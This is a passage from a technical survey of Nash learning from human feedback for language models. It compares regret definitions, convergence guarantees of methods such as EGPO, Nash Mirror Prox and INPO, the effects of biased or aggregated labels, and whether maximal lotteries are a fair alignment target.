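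*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nash Mirror Prox, which follows the same two steps. Its exact update is the same as EGPO's after rescaling the step size, although the formulas look different. Both methods have geometric last-iterate guarantees for the regularised game, but their theorems allow very different step sizes. EGPO's theorem requires a step size s ≤ 1/(λ + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible answers, while Tiapkin and colleagues allow s = 2/(1 + 2λ). For 1,000 answers and λ = 0.1, these step sizes are about 0.0005 and 1.67. Reducing the bound on the KL divergence by a factor of 100 then takes about 92,000 updates under the first theorem and 26 under the second.

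Tiapkin and colleagues also tested a practical version on a language model with 2 billion parameters, where it won 64% of comparisons with Nash-MD. This is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because the practical version replaces each exact update with one or a few gradient steps, and the judge was the same model that had supplied the training preferences.

### Reaching the Nash policy of the plain game

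A last iterate that converges in the regularised game can still lose to policies far from the reference model. One solution is to make λ small. With a uniform reference model, the regularised Nash policy has a plain dual gap of at most λ·ln|Y|, so a λ proportional to ε/ln|Y| is small enough. Nash Mirror Prox then reaches a gap of ε in about (8 ln|Y|/ε)·ln(8 ln|Y|/ε) updates.

The number of updates depends on the number of answers only through its logarithm, ln|Y|, but even that is large for a language model. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 500 positions, ln|Y| is about 5,760, and reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 71 million updates. Tiapkin and colleagues recommend a reference model that is uniform over the answers some Nash policy uses. This would help, but a developer wouldn't normally know which answers those are.

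MPO keeps λ fixed and replaces the reference model with the latest regularised Nash policy. With λ = 0.1, the earlier reference model (60% A, 20% B, 20% C) has a plain dual gap of 0.12, and the first regularised Nash policy has a gap of 0.055. Using that policy as the next reference gives about 30% A, 30% B and 40% C, with a gap of 0.03. Wang and colleagues prove that repeating this step converges to a Nash policy of the plain game, but their theorem doesn't bound the number of replacements.

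Optimistic mirror descent drops the penalty altogether. It maintains an auxiliary policy and uses the previous round's win rates to predict the current ones:

1. π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(s·J(y, π_{t−1}))
2. π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(s·J(y, π_t))

Zhang and colleagues call this method ONPO and prove that the mixture's dual gap is at most 2√D/T. But their algorithm outputs the last iterate, which the theorem doesn't cover, and they acknowledge that the last iterate of self-play may not converge when the game has no KL terms.

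Chen and colleagues partly fill this gap. They study the same exact update and prove that, after an initial period, its last iterate converges geometrically to a Nash policy of the plain game if some Nash policy gives every possible answer a positive probability. They call this condition natural, but it is very demanding for a language model, because every answer, including nonsense, would have to tie with that Nash policy.

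Their bound on the initial period is also very large because it contains the factor |Y|²/p⁶, where p is the smallest probability the limiting Nash policy gives to any answer. Since p is at most 1/|Y|, this factor is at least |Y|⁸. They cite a proof by Cai and colleagues (2024) that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even with two actions, for a broad class of algorithms that includes this one.

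### Known preferences and sampled comparisons

| Method | Output the proof covers | Game | Rate | Preferences in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Mixture | Plain | Gap of order 1/√T | Win rates from a preference model |
| Nash-MD | Last iterate | Regularised | KL of order 1/(λ²T) | Known |
| INPO | Mixture and last iterate | Regularised | Gap of order 1/√T; KL of order 1/(λ²T) | Known |
| MPO | Last iterate | Regularised, then plain | Geometric; no rate for the plain game | Known |
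| EGPO | Last iterate | Both | Geometric; order 1/ε updates for the plain game, times a factor of order \|Y\| | Known, or noisy estimates for every answer |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Last iterate | Both | Geometric; order 1/ε updates for the plain game | Known, or sampled gradients |
| ONPO | Mixture | Plain | Gap of order 1/T | Known |

The rates for the plain game leave out logarithmic factors. Most of these proofs assume exact win rates, so T counts updates rather than human comparisons. Even a "preference query" in Tiapkin and colleagues' main theorem uses the exact win rate of every answer against a policy. Their separate analysis of sampled gradients needs large batches to solve each step accurately.

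EGPO's theorem allows noise, but the noise leaves a permanent error of up to 4σ²·ln(3|Y|)/λ in KL(π*, π_T), where σ² measures the noise variance. The theorem also assumes equally accurate estimates for all answers, while a model that learns from its own samples has the least information about the answers it rarely gives.

INPO's practical algorithm has this problem. It learns from comparisons between pairs of its own answers and outputs the last policy. Nan and colleagues construct a game where, with n pairs per round, every policy up to round T has at least a constant dual gap with probability 1 − δ whenever 4n(T+1) ≤ δ·exp(1/(4λ)). For λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, INPO can use about 900 million pairs and still have this gap. For λ = 0.1 and the same δ, the condition never holds, so the result concerns only weak penalties. Nan and colleagues' method, ENPO, removes the exponential dependence by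 exploring deliberately.

INPO did well in practice despite this. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with it for three iterations and reached a win rate of 42.6% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 28.5% for an iterative version of the standard DPO method using the same preference model. The convergence theorem can't explain this result, because even with exact win rates, λ = 0.1 and C = 1, its bound on the KL divergence after three iterations is 800.

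The regret bounds of Lee and colleagues apply when the algorithm has to learn the preferences from single-bit comparisons. Dividing their Max-Best-Response bound for Greedy Sampling by T gives a guarantee for a random iterate, and Explore-Then-Commit gives a guarantee for its last iterate. But the learner has to fit an explicit model of the preferences and compute the Nash policy of the estimated game. INPO and similar methods avoid both steps by updating the language model directly.

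## How do the four definitions compare with those of dueling bandits and reward models?

Many published regret bounds use definitions that predate the four from Lee and colleagues. To turn such a bound into a guarantee for a policy, we need to know which of the four regrets it limits, and up to what factor.

In the plain game, the shortfall of π against a rival σ is s(π, σ) = 1/2 − J(π, σ). Dudík and colleagues and Saha and Krishnamurthy use a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every shortfall, but both papers also average over the learner's two answers, and this cancels the doubling. Their regrets therefore sum s(π_t, σ) + s(μ_t, σ), just as the Average definitions do. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also average over the two answers but measure preferences as probabilities, so their regret is half as large for the same play.

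### Regret against a Condorcet winner

The usual regret in early work on dueling bandits, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues trace to papers by Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims from 2009 onwards, compares both answers with a best answer. If that is a Condorcet winner W and the learner draws a_t and b_t in round t, then

average regret = Σ ½[s(a_t, W) + s(b_t, W)].

Strong regret replaces the average of the two shortfalls with the larger one, and weak regret replaces it with the smaller one. Strong regret is therefore at least the average regret, and it is at most twice the average regret because no answer has a negative shortfall against W. Weak regret can be much smaller, because it is zero whenever one of the two answers is W.

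Weak regret makes sense for a service that shows people both answers and lets them use the better one, but it is a poor measure of a policy to deploy. In the earlier example, W beats A and B with probability 0.6 each, and A beats B with probability 0.9. A learner that always draws W and B, in random order, has no weak regret. But each player's policy answers B half the time, and "always A" beats that policy in 65% of comparisons.

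Since W is a fixed rival, expected weak regret is at most Max-Nash regret, and twice the expected average regret is at most Average-Nash regret. The reverse inequalities need not hold. If both players always answer B in the same example, the average regret is 0.1 per round, but always answering A gains 0.4 against each player, so Average-Nash regret is 0.8 per round. Under strong stochastic transitivity, W is the best response to everything, so Average-Nash regret is exactly twice the expected average regret.

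All of this requires a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues tested how often one exists by sampling from 136 rankers of search results and simulating users' clicks. As they compared more rankers at once, the chance that one beat all the others fell steeply.

### Borda and Copeland scores

Other definitions score each answer in a way that works even without a Condorcet winner. The Borda score is an answer's average win rate against an opponent U that picks uniformly among all answers. The Copeland score is the number of other answers that it beats more than half the time. Regret is then the difference between the best score and the scores of the answers played. For Borda scores,

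Borda regret = Σ [max over y of J(y, U) − ½(J(π_t, U) + J(μ_t, U))].

Lee and colleagues remark that Average-Nash regret slightly resembles Borda regret. Both formulas combine the two players' payoffs, but U doesn't change with the learner's weaknesses, so Borda regret doesn't measure how easily a rival could exploit the learner. With W, A and B as above, W has a Borda score of about 0.567 and A has 0.6, because A beats B so often. A learner that always answers W has a dual gap of zero and a Borda regret of about 30 over 900 rounds. A learner that always answers A has no Borda regret, although W beats A 60% of the time.

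Dudík and colleagues object to both scores because copies of an answer can change the winner. For example, A, B and C tie on either score in the three-answer cycle, but adding A', an exact copy of A, can break the tie.

| | Borda score before | Borda score after | Answers beaten before | Answers beaten after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (and A') | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.425 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.575 | 1 | 2 |

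C now wins on both scores only because A, an answer it beats, appears twice. The Nash policy splits A's probability of one third between the two copies and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Copies matter in practice because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically, and two wordings of one answer are nearly copies.

The objection also applies to reward models. As Munos and colleagues showed, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each answer's win rate against the policy that supplied the data, so it ranks answers by a Borda score with that policy in place of U. If half of the data policy's answers are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.425 and 0.575. These are the same as with the copy, so C again gets the highest score.

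Even without copies, the scores can favour an answer that the Nash policy never gives. Dudík and colleagues construct an example with five options in which the fourth has the highest Borda and Copeland scores. The Nash policy chooses each of the first three with equal probability and never chooses the fourth, which loses to the first in 75% of comparisons. Such conflicts were rare in their search data, where the Nash policy used at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the sampled cases.

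### Policy regret uses one comparator for both players

Dudík and colleagues' own solution is the von Neumann winner, a Nash policy of the plain game. It usually needed little randomisation in their data. Among more than a million sampled preference matrices, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five rankers, and most used one or three. The data were simulated clicks on search results, so they are weak evidence of how much a language model would have to randomise.

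To measure learning, Dudík and colleagues define policy regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy. Averaged over prompts and the learner's draws for a given sequence of policies, it becomes

policy regret = max over σ of Σ [s(π_t, σ) + s(μ_t, σ)].

Average-Nash regret is not in general the same as policy regret, because it allows one rival for the max-player and another for the min-player, while policy regret uses the same rival for both. Lee and colleagues write that the two are "precisely" the same. They rewrite J(π, μ_t) − J(π_t, π) as J(π, π_t) + J(π, μ_t) − 1, which is correct, but the expression they start from already uses the same π as both rivals.

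A pair of rivals can always be two copies of one rival, so Average-Nash regret is at least as large as policy regret. The two are equal if both players use the same policies, or if one fixed rival is the strongest against both players. The second condition always holds under Bradley-Terry in the plain game. In the three-answer cycle it can fail, as the regrets per round show for players that never change their policies:

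| Max-player | Min-player | Policy regret | Average-Nash | Max-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always A | Always C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A 2/3, B 1/3 | B 1/3, C 2/3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Uniform | Always A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the max-player mixes A and B and the min-player mixes B and C, so that together they give each answer equally often. Then no single rival can gain against the pair, even though each player is exploitable on its own. So no constant multiple of policy regret bounds Average-Nash regret, or even Max-Nash regret.

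What policy regret does measure is the quality of the two players' pooled policy. Let m be the mixture of all 2T policies, half from each player. Since J is linear in each policy,

1/2 − J(m, σ) = (1/2T) Σ [s(π_t, σ) + s(μ_t, σ)]

for every rival σ. Taking the maximum over σ gives

DGap(m) = policy regret/(2T).

If we define policy regret with J_λ instead, this equation becomes an upper bound on the dual gap because the penalty is convex. A policy regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds thus guarantees that m has a dual gap of at most 0.05. This guarantee doesn't extend to the max-player's mixture. In the third row of the table, that mixture has a gap of 0.1, while the pooled policy has none.

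The algorithm that Dudík and colleagues analyse, SparringEXP4.P, nevertheless gives the stronger guarantee. It runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other and rewards each copy when its answer wins. The proof bounds each copy's regret against every fixed policy and then adds the two bounds. The fixed policies used for comparison can differ between the two copies, so the bound on policy regret, of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)) for K answers and |Π| policies, also covers Average-Nash regret on the prompts and answers that occurred. This lets Dudík and colleagues output one copy's average policy, which a bound on policy regret alone wouldn't justify.

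### Best-response regret, and why the learner has to randomise

Saha and Krishnamurthy let the rival change every round but still use one rival for both players. Averaged over prompts, their best-response regret is

Σ max over σ of [s(π_t, σ) + s(μ_t, σ)].

Best-response regret is at most Average-Best-Response regret, and here Lee and colleagues do point out that their definition gives each player a separate rival. The two definitions also give different values in the third row of the earlier table, because its players never change. Best-response regret is 0 there, and Average-Best-Response regret is 0.3 per round.

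The earlier ordering of the four regrets included Saha and Krishnamurthy's comparisons with regret against a fixed distribution (their Fact 1) and with policy regret (Fact 2). Their proof of Fact 2 first applies Hoeffding's inequality to every policy in the class to replace the drawn answers with their averages, and then lets the comparator change between rounds.

That first step is essential, because best-response regret becomes useless if the rival may respond to the answers themselves. In the three-answer cycle, suppose the rival picks its answer after seeing the learner's two:

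- If the learner draws A and B, the rival answers A, which ties with A and gains 0.3 against B.
- If it draws B and C, the rival answers B and gains 0.3 against C.
- If it draws A and C, the rival answers C and gains 0.3 against A.
- If it draws the same answer twice, the rival gains 0.3 against each copy.

The learner therefore loses at least 0.3 per round, or 270 over 900 rounds, even if it knows every preference exactly. Saha and Krishnamurthy make this argument with a cycle in which every win is certain, and conclude that regret on realised answers can't grow more slowly than T in general.

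To solve the problem, the learner has to randomise and the regret has to be computed from its probabilities, so that the rival can depend on the policy but not on the draw. Then a learner that plays the uniform policy in both seats has zero regret. A learner that can't randomise gives a predictable answer every round, and in the cycle every answer loses to another.

Policy regret on realised answers avoids this difficulty because its comparator is fixed. If the learner draws uniformly from A, B and C, a fixed rival wins some rounds and loses others, and its total gain typically grows only like √T. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) studies the same problem with a different algorithm, and the slides for the paper define both policy regret and best-response regret as averages over the learner's draw.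 A bound on "policy regret" may therefore refer to either realised answers or these averages.

### An algorithm for best-response regret

Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, turns the learning problem into ordinary regression. For each prompt with K possible answers, it works as follows.

1. A regression method predicts the outcome of every possible duel from past duels. A prediction Ŷ(i, j) is positive if it expects answer i to beat answer j.
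2. The algorithm finds a distribution p over answers such that every answer i satisfies Σ_j Ŷ(i, j)·p(j) + 2/(γ·p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ, where γ controls the amount of exploration.
3. It draws both answers independently from p, observes the winner and updates the regression.

The first term in step 2 is how well answer i is predicted to do against p. If that term is large, 2/(γ·p(i)) has to be small, so p must give answer i often. Answers that look bad can be rare, but each keeps a probability of at least 2/(γ + 5K), so the learner never stops testing them. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that such a p always exists, and that best-response regret is at most √(5KT·R), where R bounds the regression method's regret in squared error.

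MinMaxDB draws both answers from the same distribution, so it makes no difference whether its regret is measured against one comparator or two. Its best-response regret equals its Average-Best-Response regret and is twice its Max-Best-Response regret. With 10 answers, a million candidate preference functions, a million rounds and a standard regression method, R is about 27.6 and the bound on best-response regret is about 37,200. Max-Best-Response regret is then at most about 18,600, so a random iterate has an expected dual gap of at most about 0.019.

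This guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is the true preference function. It also depends on K, the number of answers, which makes it useless for a language model if every possible text counts as a separate answer. Saha and Schapire extend the theory to continuous sets of answers, with regret of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors, where a dimension d replaces K.

### Converting regret in reward to regret in win probability

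Work that assumes an underlying score usually measures regret in units of that score. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) adds the gaps between the best possible reward and each of the two policies' expected rewards. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) averages the two gaps, so the same play has half the regret.

Under Bradley-Terry, we can convert these quantities to shortfalls. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 4. An answer that scores Δ less than the best answer has a shortfall against it of

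1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) − 1/2.

As a function of Δ, this curve starts at zero with a slope of 1/4 and flattens as Δ grows. It therefore stays below the line 0.25Δ. It also stays above the straight line that joins its two ends, and at Δ = 4 its height is 0.482, so that line has a slope of about 0.12. Hence

0.12Δ ≤ shortfall ≤ 0.25Δ.

These bounds still hold after averaging over answers and prompts. In the plain game, the top-scored answer is the best response to every policy, so a policy whose average score is 0.2 below the best has a dual gap between 0.024 and 0.05. Summed over rounds, Max-Best-Response regret is between 0.12 and 0.25 times the max-player's reward regret, and Average-Best-Response regret is between 0.12 and 0.25 times the regret that Feng and Fu use. The Nash-type regrets satisfy the same bounds because the best response never changes. If reward regret is of order √T or log T, all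 four regrets therefore grow at that same rate.

The lower factor depends on the range of scores. It is 0.025 for scores between 0 and 20, since a policy can lose many points of reward without losing much more than half a win per comparison. Feng and Fu's assumptions use the smallest slope of the curve, which is about 0.018 at Δ = 4. That slope matters for learning scores from comparisons, because at that difference an extra 0.1 points changes the win probability by less than 0.002. Using the slope to convert regrets, instead of the lower factor for the same range, would weaken the lower bound by a factor of nearly seven.

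Pacchiano and colleagues also define a regret in terms of preferences and prove that it is equivalent to their score regret up to constants when scores are small. Lee and colleagues equate this regret, too, with Average-Nash regret, but the difference between them is not only a factor of two. Pacchiano and colleagues calculate the preference between two policies by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between their average scores, whereas J averages the win probabilities of individual answers.

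Averaging scores before comparing two policies, instead of averaging the results of comparisons between their answers, can reverse which policy is preferred. Suppose one policy gives an answer with score 4 in 30% of cases and an answer with score 0 otherwise, and a second policy always gives an answer with score 1. The first has the higher average score, 1.2, and the formula in *Dueling RL* gives it a 55% chance of winning. In actual comparisons between their answers, it wins only 47.4% of the time, because an answer with score 4 still counts as at most one win per comparison. Reward regret and win-rate regret have the same optimal policies in the plain game, but they can rank two imperfect policies differently.

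### With a KL penalty, the two optima differ

Once the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, even the optimal policies differ. Standard RLHF maximises the average score minus λ·KL(π, π_ref). Define

π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ).

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective leaves a constant minus λ·KL(π, π_r). The objective is therefore highest at π = π_r. For the regularised preference game, the best-response formula of Zhou and colleagues implies that the Nash policy satisfies

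π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(J(y, π*)/λ).

The reward optimum depends on an answer's score, while the Nash policy depends on the answer's win rate against the Nash policy itself. Under Bradley-Terry, both favor answers with higher scores, but by different amounts. A one-point difference in score changes a win rate by at most 0.25. So with the same λ, the Nash policy shifts the log-odds between two answers away from the reference model's log-odds by at most a quarter as much as the reward optimum does.

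Take three answers with scores 4, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference model.

| Policy | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward optimum, λ = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Reward optimum, λ = 4 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Nash policy, λ = 1 | 43.5% | 31.9% | 24.6% |

Multiplying λ by 4 in the reward problem brings its optimum closer to the Nash policy, but no choice of λ makes the two equal. The scores are evenly spaced, so the reward optimum always has the same ratio between the first two probabilities as between the last two. For the Nash policy these ratios differ, at about 1.37 and 1.30, because win rates level off as score differences grow.

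Because of this, low regret in one problem does not imply low regret in the other. If both players use the reward optimum π_r for λ = 1 in every round, their penalised reward regret is zero. But their shortfall against the Nash policy π* in the regularised game is KL(π_r, π*), about 0.44 per round, so all four regularised regrets grow in proportion to T. Conversely, a learner that always plays the Nash policy has no regularised regret in the game but loses about 0.69 points of penalised reward per round. The reward optimum wins 69% of plain comparisons with the Nash policy. It does badly in the regularised game only because λ = 1 there subtracts one whole win for each unit of KL divergence, while in the reward problem it subtracts one point of score.

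## Which definition fits the aim of aligning a language model?

Lee and colleagues choose Max-Best-Response regret for their own bounds because only the max-player's policy, the one users will get, ultimately matters. Ye and colleagues start from the same idea and aim for a single main-agent policy with a regularised dual gap of at most ε.

This is a good reason to leave out the min-player, but it doesn't justify the rest of the definition. If users only get the final policy, they never see the max-player's earlier policies either, so there is no reason to add up those policies' dual gaps. The argument also leaves open whether a rival may change between rounds.

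The right definition of regret depends on who reads the answers during training, what users get, and whether rivals can adapt to the current policy. Four common situations lead to different choices.

| Situation | Who reads the training answers | What users get | What to keep small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labellers, one release | Labellers | One final policy | The final policy's dual gap |
| Live product showing two answers | Users | Both players' answers | An Average regret |
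| Every checkpoint released in turn | Labellers or users | Each max-player policy for a while | Max-Best-Response regret |
| Preferences that fit a score | Labellers or users | Any of the above | Reward regret |

### Paid labellers and one final model

The developer pays the same fee for a comparison whether the two answers are good or bad, so the dual gap of the released policy, which bandit researchers call simple regret, is what matters. Cumulative regret is useful here only for proving bounds on that gap, through online-to-batch conversion.

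Choosing an algorithm by its cumulative regret can lead to a worse model. In the earlier example, the schedule with the best regret bound gave a final guarantee ten times weaker than constant exploration did.

Developers rarely know when training will stop, since a budget cut or an early launch could end it. A learner can prepare for this by keeping two policies, one for gathering comparisons and one to release if training stopped now. A bound on the second policy's gap after every round covers an early stop. Developers may still prefer low regret because a learner that only explores could have nothing fit to release, but a bound on cumulative regret does not cover an early stop, because the policy in use when training stops may be one of the bad ones.

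Labellers may also have to read disturbing answers while the learner explores, but a direct limit on such answers addresses this problem better than a limit on regret does.

### A live product that shows users both answers

Some chat services occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. People rely on those answers, so the min-player's exploration can leave them with worse ones, and only the Average regrets count this harm. In such a service, Greedy Sampling could have logarithmic Max-Best-Response regret even if a policy that never stops exploring generated half the answers in its comparisons.

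Average-Nash regret is usually enough to measure what users lose. It is zero in the earlier example where both players cycle through A, B and C. Zero is a fair measure if each round has a different user, because the users as a group get the same mix of answers as they would from the uniform Nash policy. If a competitor can respond to the current version of the product, the right measure is Average-Best-Response regret, which was 540 in that example.

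Weak regret is a reasonable measure when a user who sees two answers can use the better one, as with restaurant suggestions. The case for it is weaker for a question about drug interactions, where the user may be unable to tell which answer is right. Reading both answers also takes time, whatever the question.

Most conversations show only one answer. Suppose one conversation in 100 shows two, with the min-player giving one of them and the max-player giving every other answer. In 100 conversations, the max-player's dual gap then counts 100 times and the min-player's once. If the gaps are 0.001 and 0.1, each player contributes 0.1 to the total. A Max regret would leave out half of this total, while an Average regret over the comparison rounds alone would attribute 99% of it to the min-player. Because each Average regret is a sum of two parts, an operator can bound the parts separately and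 weight them by how often each player is used.

### Every checkpoint released in turn

Max-Best-Response regret best describes the situation where a company releases each new checkpoint, because every max-player policy then serves users for a time and a competitor can study it. Suppose weekly releases answer A, B and C in turn for 39 weeks. As in the earlier cycling examples, Max-Nash regret is zero, although a rival that knows the current release beats it 80% of the time.

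Real competitors need time to adapt, so Max-Best-Response regret may be too pessimistic. A competitor that takes a week to respond would always be responding to the previous release, and in this cycle it would lose 80% of comparisons. But if the company kept each answer for 13 weeks, the same competitor would win 80% of comparisons in 12 of those weeks, while the best fixed rival would still gain nothing over the full 39 weeks. A company seldom knows how quickly its competitors can respond, and a bound on Max-Best-Response regret holds however quickly they do.

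The sum counts a release used by a thousand people as much as one used by a million, and one very bad release can go unnoticed among many good ones. Weighting each release by its number of users fixes the first problem, but the second requires a separate limit on each release's dual gap.

### Preferences that a score describes well

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, reward regret is enough in the plain game, because it matches all four regrets up to constant factors. With a KL penalty, the reward optimum and the Nash policy differ at the same λ, but a change of payoff removes the difference. Ye and colleagues point out that the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), could replace the win probability P as the payoff. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y'), so the regularised payoff becomes

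U(π) − U(π'), where U(π) = the average score of π − λ·KL(π, π_ref).

Each player now maximises its own penalised reward, so the reward optimum π_r is the best response to every policy. A rival gains nothing by changing its policy between rounds, so Max-Nash and Max-Best-Response regret both equal Σ [U(π_r) − U(π_t)], the max-player's penalised reward regret. The Average regrets add the corresponding sum for the min-player.

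A score may not fit human preferences. Ye and colleagues mention that learned Bradley-Terry models are right only about 70% of the time, and suggest that this difficulty of fit may be the reason. The 70% figure is weak evidence of a poor fit, because individual judgments are random. If the preferred answer won each comparison with probability 0.7, a perfect model would also agree with 70% of the labels.

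It is more informative to check the predicted probabilities. Suppose the score model's win probability is within b of the true one for every pair of answers. Averaging over answers can't increase the error, so J(π, σ) is also within b of its predicted value for every rival σ, and

true dual gap ≤ predicted dual gap + b.

A policy that maximises the score has a predicted gap of zero in the plain game, so with b = 0.02 it wins at least 48% of comparisons against any rival. In the three-answer cycle, the fitted scores predict 0.5 for every pair, so b = 0.3, and "always A" has a dual gap of 0.3. Reward regret suffices when b is small compared with the developer's target gap. The developer cannot observe the largest error over all possible answers, so they have to estimate b on answers from the policy and from strong rivals.

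### Low regret on biased labels

All four definitions measure regret against a preference function, which in practice comes from particular labellers. If the labellers' preferences differ from those of the intended users by up to b for each pair, then by the inequality above, each Max regret can be up to b·T larger for the users than for the labellers, and each Average regret up to 2b·T larger.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A to B, but only 40% of users do. A policy that always chooses A has zero regret on the labels but a dual gap of 0.1 for the users.

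Combining raters' labels can cause a similar error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent alignment projects replace several raters' judgments of a pair with the majority's choice. For example, if A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.6, the majority vote turns all three into certain wins, which makes the uniform policy the Nash policy. In the original game, the Nash policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The uniform policy has a dual gap of 0.1 in that game because always answering A beats it 60% of the time.

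*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret that such errors make unavoidable. In each round, a learner compares its own attempt at a task with a reference policy's attempt and receives one label from each of M sources, such as human annotators or reward models. Each source's preference probabilities differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over T rounds. Regret is the best achievable win rate against the reference policy minus the learner's win rate, summed over the rounds.

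Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, they prove that

- their algorithm's regret is at most of order √(T/M) + ω
- every algorithm has regret of at least order max(√(T/M), ω) in some instance
- a standard method that pools all labels and ignores the bias can have regret of order min(ω√T, T).

With 10,000 rounds and four sources, √(T/M) is 50. A bias of 0.01 per comparison gives ω = 100, so the bias matters more than the randomness of the labels. Increasing the number of sources to 100 would reduce √(T/M) to 10 but leave ω at 100. Ignoring even a bias of 0.001, which gives ω = 10, can greatly increase regret. The third result then gives 1,000, compared with 60 for their algorithm. These figures leave out the constants, so they show only how the terms compare. If ω grows in proportion to T, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T.

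This regret uses a fixed opponent, so it isn't one of the four, but a short argument gives the same kind of limit for them. Suppose there are two answers, A and B. Users prefer A with probability 1/2 + ε in one possible world and prefer B with that probability in another, but the labels are fair coin flips in both. The learner therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it answers A with probability p on average, its average dual gap is (1 − p)·ε in the first world and p·ε in the second. One of these is at least ε/2, so all four plain regrets are at least εT/2, half the total bias, in one of the worlds. Likewise, no number of labels can guarantee that a final policy's gap is below ε/2.

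A KL penalty limits the damage biased labels can do. In the regularised Nash policy, the odds between two answers differ from the reference model's odds by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), however biased the labels are. That factor is about 2.7 for λ = 1 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Ye and colleagues accordingly say that the choice of penalty reflects how far the developer trusts the preference data. But a strong penalty also preserves the reference model's flaws.

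### Is a Nash policy the right target when people disagree?

Even with perfect labels, regret only measures progress towards a Nash policy, not whether that policy is a good way to settle disagreements. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, the Nash policy of the plain game is called the maximal lottery.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues argue that the maximal lottery is a good target for alignment. They cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying probabilistic versions of the fairness conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. That theorem states that no deterministic rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy all of those conditions.

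They also trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. In one experiment, two fifths of the simulated people preferred red, then green, then blue, and the other three fifths preferred blue, then red, then green. Standard RLHF almost always answered red, while the self-play method SPO almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When they removed green, RLHF switched to blue and SPO didn't change. With cyclic preferences, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time and RLHF settled on one of them. These results confirm that the training methods reach the outcomes that theory predicts, but a single prompt with three one-word answers is much simpler than ordinary use of a language model.

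It is also debatable whether blue is the better answer. Two fifths of the people rank it last, while nobody ranks red last. Suppose everyone values their favourite colour at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If the majority values red at 0.9, the average value of red is 0.94 and that of blue is 0.6. If the majority values red at only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better. The rankings, and therefore all the comparisons, are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that comparisons can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average value, because they don't record how strongly people feel.

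The Nash policy has the best worst-case guarantee under this limitation. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues, who assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that comparisons follow Bradley-Terry, with scores equal to the values times a constant k. The results concern the highest average value that any policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the chosen policy. For large k, this ratio is at most about k/2 for the Nash policy, and no other rule based on one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller one. For reward learning without a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about k. But even the Nash policy might achieve only a fifth of the possible value when k = 10. Collecting more comparisons from each person would help more than changing the algorithm, because under mild conditions two per person are enough to identify how the different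 types of preference are distributed.

The Nash target doesn't always represent minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy always gives that answer. Liu and colleagues note that, without ties, a Nash policy that randomises uses at least three answers, so a two-way disagreement never leads to a mixture. In the colour experiment, the favourite of 40% of people almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues still argue that the Nash target preserves minority preferences, because a Condorcet winner is unlikely among many answers and the Nash policy randomises without one. But randomising doesn't guarantee that minorities are represented, and in their simulation with only three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produced a cycle.

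In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff could do better. They replace the win probability P with Ψ(P), for some function Ψ, and examine the resulting Nash policies when there are no ties.

One property tested is Smith consistency, which means that a method only gives answers from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, a method is Smith consistent exactly when Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2. Both the win probability and the log-odds meet these conditions. Several preference models in practical use don't, because their predictions for the two orders of a pair need not sum to 1. Averaging the prediction for one order with 1 minus the prediction for the other restores the symmetry.

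If a Condorcet winner exists, the method chooses it as long as the preference model gets the direction of every majority right, even if it gets their sizes wrong. The Nash policy is therefore robust to labelling errors when majorities are large, but a small bias can change the policy when they are narrow.

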